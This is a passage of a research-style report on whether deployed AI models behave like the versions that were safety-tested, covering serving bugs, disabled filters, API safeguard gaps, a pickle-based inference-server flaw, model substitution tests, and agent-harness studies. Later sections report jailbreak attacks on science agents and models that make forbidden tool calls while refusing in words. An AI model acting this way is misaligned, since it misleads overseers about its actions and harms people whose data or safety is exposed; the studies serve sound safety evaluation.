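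Serving software also determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each change remain available. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in a change introduced on 26 March 2026. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model continued to edit files and run tools with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

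Anthropic reported a loss of quality, not of safety, but the same record can also contain an agent's reasons for caution. For example, a model that had concluded a folder held the only copy of some data might no longer have access to that conclusion when choosing which files to delete.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

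The system prompt can also contain safety rules, like those behind Claude's higher harmless response rate on claude.ai. Political neutrality depends on both the weights and the prompt. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, then adds explicit instructions on neutrality to every conversation on claude.ai. Developers who use the API get the trained model but have to supply those instructions themselves.

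An instruction can also do unexpected damage. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the models in Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss in performance. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

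Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. The tests it describes measure how well the models work, and would catch a drop in refusals only if they also included harmful requests.

### How the engine picks a token

Sampling settings determine how the engine chooses among probable tokens. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of beginning a refusal and a 10 percent chance of beginning a harmful answer. With greedy decoding, it always refuses. At temperature 1, it complies one time in ten. At temperature 2, it complies one time in four, because halving the logits reduces the ratio between the two probabilities from 9 to √9, or 3. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with altered sampling settings and showed that real models can be this sensitive.

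Defaults matter because most people don't change them. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Users could raise it again, and Anthropic redesigned the display to make this clearer, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

### Three faults in August 2025

The engine can also pick the wrong tokens even when every setting is correct. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and says it holds all three to "strict equivalence standards". In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three overlapping bugs to which Anthropic traced the complaints.

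| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, worst on 31 August | Some requests went to the wrong servers |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Odd characters or broken code in answers |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | The engine chose worse text too often |

At the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. The descriptions of the effects come from The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company had mitigations in place for all three faults by 12 September.

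The compiler fault affected top-k, the step that finds the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version, and a hidden bug in Google's XLA compiler made it return wrong results on TPUs. Such errors could affect safety. For example, if the first token of a refusal has a probability of 90 percent and top-k wrongly discards it, the engine has to choose from the tokens that make up the other 10 percent. The published figures measure answer quality, so they don't show whether refusals changed.

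The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. The complaints didn't point to one cause because, in the company's words, "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

A general test could miss such a fault. If misrouted requests failed 5 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.8 points even at the worst hour. In a test with 1,000 prompts, a change that small could easily be due to chance. A test run on GPUs would not have triggered the TPU faults.

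Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, objected that the company's published test for the compiler bug only printed results, whereas a proper unit test would check them automatically. The objection is reasonable, because a program that compares the approximate top-k with an exact one on every type of chip could find this kind of fault without thousands of prompts. Evaluations are still necessary for faults that nobody has thought to check for.

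### A filter that an internal setting switched off

A provider can run its filters on one route to a model and not on another. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

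The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Someone might normally notice a failed filter from a gap in the records, but this setting also removed the evidence that the filter was off.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. This suggests that serious misuse was rare, though the model may have missed some.

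The models still had their safety training, so they could refuse on their own, but Anthropic retroactively judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), neither of the two risk ratings that rose went above "low".

### The same model through two interfaces

Researchers usually test models through an API because they can send many questions automatically, but most people use a website or app. In 2024, Proof News asked Claude through its API whether climate change is a hoax, and Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides. Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the idea that it is a hoax. One answer from each is too few to show how often the two differ, but Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that their APIs did not include the election safeguards added to their chatbots.

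Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots. The Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using questions that voters actually ask.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones for one Michigan congressional district.

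Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG did part of its research through an API. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

IFPG's comparison is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but it was internal, and Bot Mutiny's summary gives neither its size nor its results. The comparison may also have left out a safeguard that appears outside the answer. On claude.ai, a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner directing the user to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information, which makes a wrong deadline in the answer less dangerous.

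The API and web answers may also have differed in whether Claude could search the web, which matters because its training data stops at a fixed date. In Anthropic's April tests, two models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time when asked about the midterms. If only the API answers had lacked web search, they should have contained more outdated dates than the web answers, and IFPG would probably have noticed.

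A larger comparison could settle much of this if testers sent the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and scored the text and the banner separately. If one interface was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, they would need about 495 questions to show that the two error rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, according to Singh's formula for equivalence tests.

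Whichever side is right about claude.ai, users of a voting guide built on the API with the testers' settings would get answers like the ones IFPG scored, without the banner.

NPR also ran its own test, in which all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four of them, including Claude, listed candidates to consider. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that the lists reflected criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently improved Claude's default instructions for such requests on claude.ai. Developers who write their own prompts for the API don't get that improvement. In a one-week sample, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found such requests in about 0.01 percent of US conversations on claude.ai.

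### Unsafe code copied between inference engines

Serving software can also have ordinary security faults, which a model's safety training does not protect against. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that several major inference engines had the same critical vulnerability. Oligo Security, which found it, named the pattern ShadowMQ.

Large models often run as several processes, perhaps on different machines, that exchange messages. The affected engines sent these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. A pickled object can contain instructions that run as soon as a program unpacks it. This is acceptable if every message comes from a trusted machine, but the engines didn't check who sent them, so someone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

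Oligo Security first found the flaw in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models, and then found nearly identical code elsewhere. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. The developers had copied the code without the conditions that would have made it safe. The table shows the projects' status when Oligo published its findings.

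| Software | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages are authentic |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | Made no fix |

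Meta and Modular removed the need to trust the sender, while Nvidia made the software verify the sender. Either approach can work, but Nvidia's also depends on keeping its verification key secret. DigiconAsia reports that TensorRT-LLM was fixed in version 0.18.2 but that vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable. A company with a recent vLLM could therefore still be exposed if it chose the old engine.

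An attacker who can run code on an inference server may be able to change the system prompt, switch off a filter or replace the weights. The model's refusal rate would then have been measured on a configuration that the server no longer runs.

### Faults and absent safeguards

The routing, compiler and caching faults were unintended. Anthropic could fix them on its own servers or in an update, which made the earlier test results relevant again. The same is true of the ShadowMQ flaws, except that everyone who runs an affected engine has to install the fix.

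The API never included claude.ai's system prompt or election banner, and neither was part of the model's weights, so there is no fault to repair. The developer has to write a prompt, add filters and test the combination. The contractor platforms did lose their filters through a fault, but those filters were also outside the weights, so restoring them did not require retraining the model.

Developers can replace a missing safeguard only if they know it is missing. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told Proof News that companies should at least disclose which safeguards they provide and which they leave to developers. Anthropic's commercial terms at the time made developers responsible for evaluating whether the API's output was appropriate for their use.

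Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers set a minimum score for each kind of risk and review any update that falls below one, even if the average improves. They tried this by hand on 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Sonnet 4's code for one database task passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change by the provider, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. They acknowledge that a customer who sees such a result can't tell whether the weights, the safety policies or the serving software changed, or whether anything changed at all.

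## Whether the deployed model is the one that was tested

A customer who notices a change in a hosted model's answers often knows little about the model beyond its name. Whether the developer's safety scores still apply depends on what has changed in the system served under that name.

### Four senses of "the same model"

Two deployments may share a name, the weights, the whole configuration, or their behaviour to within a stated margin. For example, a bank might test a model called M, find that it refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, and decide that it could accept 97 percent. If the provider then trains new weights and sells them as M, only the name is the same. If it restores the old weights but adds a system prompt that tells the model to be more obliging, the weights match the ones the bank tested but the configuration doesn't. If it removes the prompt but some of its new processors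 are faulty, the configuration matches too, but the refusal rate could still be 94 percent, which is below the bank's minimum.

Behaviour can also stay the same when the weights change. For example, an 8-bit copy may refuse requests as often as the original. The bank ultimately cares about behaviour, but it would have to repeat its tests to confirm that the behaviour hasn't changed. In practice, people rely on the model's name or on what the provider says about the weights and configuration.

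### What providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) searched the public documents and interfaces of nine developers and seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models). They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider doesn't disclose.

All nine developers offer model names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that will always refer to the same version. Developers also offer general names, or aliases, which they can point to a new version at any time. Two of the nine publish a list of the version each alias currently refers to. The alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek documented ten releases under that name.

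Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that it tested and that customers can request, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API lists dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so customers can't tell which one produced the results. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering them is the one in the safety report.

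Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the quantization of each model it serves. It lists gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without stating a precision. Some quantized copies refuse far less often than their originals, and customers of the other six hosts can't tell whether that risk applies to them. Hosts can also add protection. Microsoft's Azure, for example, serves OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't include.

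One author did the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence. The scores measure what hosts disclose, so a host that says nothing about quantization may still be running the original weights.

### Comparing answers

An outsider can still send the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the endpoint, the address where a provider offers the model, and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and calculates

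D = E[s(a, a′)] + E[s(b, b′)] − 2E[s(a, b)],

where a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two from the endpoint, E is the average over such pairs, and s counts the positions at which two answers have the same character.

Suppose every answer is either A or B. The trusted copy answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, while the endpoint gives each letter half the time. Two answers agree with probability 0.68 if both come from the copy, and 0.5 if both come from the endpoint or one comes from each. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the endpoint had the same 80–20 split, D would be zero.

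With a limited number of answers, D will rarely be exactly zero even when the models are identical. To control false alarms, the tester can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If the real grouping gives a larger D than 99 percent of the random ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. Two identical sources would be judged different about 1 percent of the time.

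In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model (one whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, so 16-bit rounding alone didn't count. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they would expect to flag fewer than one of the 31 by mistake. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the results with any tested provider before publication.

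Later tests are much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average logarithms of the probabilities that the API reports at different times. The test can detect one step of additional training. Checking hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. In more than four months of monitoring, the researchers found 2.2 likely changes a year per endpoint at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. But only 23 percent of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

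In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by looking for prompts on which the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature close to zero, the answers to these prompts are very sensitive to changes in the model, and the tester needs to see only the text.

### Resellers and substituted models

Some resellers offer access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a program that identifies models from their answers. The answers from 11 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. This is strong evidence of substitution but not proof. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly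 flagged 3 percent of genuine endpoints and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent.

An endpoint can also pass several identity tests and still perform badly. One reseller's endpoint, sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched that model's fingerprint, and the equality test found no difference from Google's API on mathematics or science questions. Yet the endpoint answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's API. The equality test did find a difference on two sets of harmful requests, so its results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

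Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test resellers with five simple questions, such as a request to choose a letter, number or colour. Models favour different answers, so the tester asks each question 50 times and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's API. A test of this size reliably detected most substitutions among 16 models, and for the four models whose costs the researchers estimated, it cost less than five cents.

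However, the test also detects changes in configuration. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's model but added an instruction, such as one to answer in lower case, the test detected a difference at least 99 percent of the time. A dishonest reseller could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model.

Testers can check a reseller's model by comparing it with a trusted copy. They can run that copy themselves if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model they have to use the developer's API. A reseller of a closed model that passes has therefore matched the developer's current service, and nobody outside the company can confirm that this service matches the model in the safety report.

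### One Kimi model at several hosts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly checks an endpoint for changes. For each fingerprint, the program sends the endpoint 800 short requests and converts the answers into lists of numbers. It then measures how far the new fingerprint is from a baseline and adds up the evidence of change over successive checks. When the total crosses a threshold, the program records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

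The researchers tried this on a model they controlled. The program detected a change of model family, version, inference engine or quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Leshin and colleagues then monitored a version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at several hosts. In November 2025, they detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint but found one at nearly every check of DeepInfra's. In December, their program flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. They point out that a provider may spread requests over different machines, which can make an endpoint vary all the time. DeepInfra's results therefore don't show that it kept updating the model.

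### A developer's conformance test

Moonshot tests other companies' deployments of its models because users complained that tool calls worked less reliably at some hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from the official API. One score measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests. If P is the share of the host's calls that the official API also makes, and R is the share of the official API's calls that the host also makes, the score is

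F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Another score is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The official API averaged an F1 of 84 percent over repeated runs, with a minimum of 82.7 percent. Moonshot accepts any F1 above 80 percent, and 12 of the 14 outside deployments of the Kimi K2 version that Leshin and colleagues monitored met this standard on 15 November 2025. The table shows four hosts.

| Host | F1 | Tool calls in a valid format |
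| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together AI | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

A host can get a low score even if it hasn't altered the weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the released weights produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. The main cause was a missing marker at the start of the assistant's turn. Another fault garbled empty messages, and vLLM rejected some calls because their labels had a slightly different form.

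After Moonshot corrected the chat template, valid calls rose to 1,007, but another 318 were invalid. In some of these, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that limits the model to the tools in the current request. An operator who withdraws a tool partway through a conversation might rely on that component, but it doesn't come with the weights.

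Moonshot AI released a broader verifier with a later model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the verifier's six checks, which cover sampling settings, two kinds of image task, long mathematics problems, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the checks measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a copy of the model that had become less safe.

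### Hashes, disclosure and tests

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a developer has published a model's hash, anyone who downloads the model can confirm that the file is the one the developer released. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash and keeps old deployments available, so a tester can return to the exact version used in an earlier test. The customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the files it has labelled.

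*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to reduce that trust. The provider publishes a hash of its model without revealing the weights. With each answer, it sends a code that commits it to a record of the logits, so it can't change the record later without detection. Random audits use verifiable computation, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran as stated. The provider has to build all this into its service.

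| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Who must cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content hash | The files match an earlier copy exactly | Prompts, filters and hardware outside the hashed files | The host, unless the customer runs the model |
| Disclosure | What the provider says it runs | Errors, omissions and later changes | The provider |
| Behavioural test | Answers to the test prompts differ from a reference | The cause, and differences on other prompts | Whoever supplies the reference |
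| Hash with random audits | The computation is consistent with the published hash | Whether the hashed model is safe | The provider |

Testers can run a behavioural test without the provider's help, but they may need its permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so through a ban on competing uses.

### Whether a detected change matters

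A provider could fairly object that these tests mostly detect harmless changes. DeepInfra's endpoint seemed to change at nearly every check in November 2025, but it passed Moonshot's tool-call test that month with every call in a valid format. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in programming accuracy (R² = 0.392). A test built on near-ties is even more likely to react to small changes in arithmetic, but batching, which can cause such changes, rarely changed refusals in most of the small models Kadadekar tested.

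A change can also make a model appear safer. Zhang and colleagues tried to get round models' safety training and scored how harmful the answers were. In one test, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for Google's API. In another, one reseller's version of GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official version. A model that answers medical questions badly may also give less usable harmful answers, so the lower Gemini scores may not reflect better refusals.

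So a detected change removes a reason to rely on the old score, but it isn't evidence that the model has become less safe. A customer can run a cheap identity test and repeat the safety tests if it detects a change. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar rule, under which providers would update their documentation after a general drift in behaviour but repeat the full evaluation after a significant change in refusals. A provider with a kernel contract could check a refusal limit before making the switch.

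The alarm will miss some losses, as the medical results show, so a customer who depends on refusals also needs to test them on a regular schedule. The alarm would go off almost constantly at an endpoint like DeepInfra's, so it would make more sense there to spread the safety prompts over several days and measure the service as it varies.

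## Refusal in chat and conduct in agent frameworks

A customer may confirm that a host serves exactly the weights the developer tested, then run them in an agent harness the developer has never seen. The harness can change the model's instructions and other context, how many times the model runs, which tools it can use and the form of its output.

Suppose a hospital employee asks for a colleague's medical record without a valid reason. A chat assistant has no access to the record, so it can't reveal anything even if it agrees to help. An agent may have instructions to complete every task efficiently, descriptions of the hospital's databases in its context and a tool that retrieves records. It may also split the task over several calls to the model, none of which includes the employee's whole request. One tool call is enough to retrieve the record, whatever the model then writes to the employee,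 so an agent has to refrain from making that call as well as refuse in words, which would be enough in chat.

### Benchmark questions in three harnesses

Gringras gave six models the same benchmark questions directly and through three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The models were February 2026 versions, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmarks measured social bias, agreement with common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

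In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The only tools in this experiment were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and then combines the results.

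Across the four benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 percent for ReAct, 75.0 percent for the multi-agent harness and 68.6 percent for map-reduce. Gringras had set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance, and the 90 percent confidence intervals for the ReAct and multi-agent harnesses lay within it.

The averages conceal large differences between models, especially for map-reduce.

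| Model | Change in overall score under map-reduce (points) | Change in resistance to sycophancy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | No data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the same sycophancy questions, the rate at which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. The average for the five models changed by only 0.4 points.

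One possible cause is how much of the user's description reached the sub-questions. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the models resisted 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.7 percent otherwise. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them about twice as often as Llama 4's. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and questions that invite such details may be harder, so the pattern is weak evidence about the cause.

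### Missing answer options

Gringras attributes much of the map-reduce loss to how the benchmarks measure safety. Three of the four are multiple-choice tests. When the model divided a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options, so most of the reasoning went into questions that were no longer multiple-choice. The final call included the options, but the model then had to fit its earlier answers to them. In a sample of logged runs, half of the original prompts contained option markers, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts did.

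To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question, with a note to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions about bias and misconceptions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
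| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the missing options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss on these two benchmarks, though the added note may also have contributed to the recovery.

Another experiment changed the question format without dividing up the questions. Five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 points higher for misconceptions and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. On bias, the same GPT-5.2 model scored 90.0 percent in multiple-choice form and 99.2 percent in open-ended form.

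An unknown part of these gaps comes from how the answers were scored. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between two ways of measuring safety, and argues that a drop in score under map-reduce does not straightforwardly show that a model has become less safe. The argument is convincing for the part of the drop that the missing options explain. The drop still matters to anyone who uses this harness for similar questions, because the final answers are wrong more often.

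The instructions in each call can matter more than the number of calls. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias benchmark changed by less than 4 points in every model. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, it fell by 2.3 to 22.0 points in all six models. The models more often said the answer could not be determined, even when the passage gave it. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions raised accuracy on the misconceptions benchmark by up to 18.7 points.

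These results provide little evidence about agents that can do damage, because the harnesses had no access to email, files or databases. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results lowers the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Harmful requests to science agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested five existing research harnesses that give a language model scientific instructions and tools. They sent 50 openly harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without each harness. They sent every request to each model three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. The table shows the failure rates for undisguised requests.

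| Model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Each request is worth 2 points, so many of the small differences amount to one or two requests. DrugAgent's effect on the first three models is far too large to explain this way. Counting the worst of three answers makes the effect look larger, but GPT-5.2's harmful compliance still rose from 1.3 percent to 50.0 percent with DrugAgent when averaged over single answers.

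GPT-6-Luna's failure rate hardly changed, but its explicit refusal rate fell from 46.0 percent without a harness to 8.7 percent with DrugAgent. Only 1.3 percent of its answers with DrugAgent were harmful, so most were neither recognizable refusals nor harmful enough to count. Some may have been incomplete or wrong, and Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve. The refusal count comes from a keyword search, so it may be too low.

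Scientific ability doesn't explain the failures either. ChemToolAgent and DrugAgent both made harmful answers more common, though ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62 to 68 percent and DrugAgent lowered it to 28 percent. STELLA raised the score to 76 percent and left the failure rate at 2 percent.

Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that adapts to the model's earlier answers. It succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-5.5 without a harness, but on 38 to 60 percent with one. GPT-6-Luna's results had been stable with undisguised requests, but under this attack its rate rose from 2 percent without a harness to between 8 and 30 percent with one. The CACTUS harness lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 56 percent to 36 percent. They ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination, so its variation from run to run is unknown.

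Turning off tools made little difference to the attack's success rate. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 56 percent of requests to the full Biomni harness and 60 percent without its tools. Turning off STELLA's external tools or its memory changed the rate by 2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory, because removing one part of a harness can disrupt the rest. The instructions and the repeated calls remain possible causes.

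GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work. The failure rates are therefore better evidence of a change in how often the models comply with harmful requests than of a change in the danger to the public.

### A refusal in words and a forbidden call

When an agent has tools, its written answer may not reflect what it did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Fixed rules determined which tool calls were forbidden, so this part of the scoring did not depend on a language model's judgement. The study covers 17,420 runs, including some with harmless requests.

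In some runs, a model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that every action was authorized, this happened in 219 runs, about 5 percent of the runs with harmful requests under that prompt. Someone who read only the final messages would count these runs as refusals. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 with a system prompt that encouraged tool use, where 211 of its 266 written refusals accompanied a forbidden call.

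A refusal after a tool call can still do some good. The model may have retrieved private data, recognized the problem and declined to pass the data on. But it has still accessed data it shouldn't have, and if the tool had sent money or deleted a file, the refusal would have come too late to prevent it.

The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. When given harmful requests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of runs under the safety instructions, 31 percent under neutral instructions and 16 percent under instructions that encouraged tool use. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 95, 80 and 74 percent.

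Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its reluctance to use tools at all. With neutral instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. This comparison may be unfair to Claude because it excludes every run without a tool call, and making no call was often the right response to these harmful requests.

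When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share of DeepSeek V3.2 runs without a forbidden call rose from 21 to 50 percent. Tool avoidance explains this increase better than safer tool use does. With the encouragement, the model made about half as many calls, for unknown reasons. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14 to 22 percent.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a rule in the harness that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as they did without it, but their answers revealed less private data. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation, then concluded that it could use the tools because they had their own access controls. The rule blocked the calls in that run, but they would have succeeded in a harness without it.

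### Conditioned divergence

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, adapted Cartagena and Teixeira's design to ask how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They paired each harmful chat request with a version for a model with tools, and defined the conditioned divergence as

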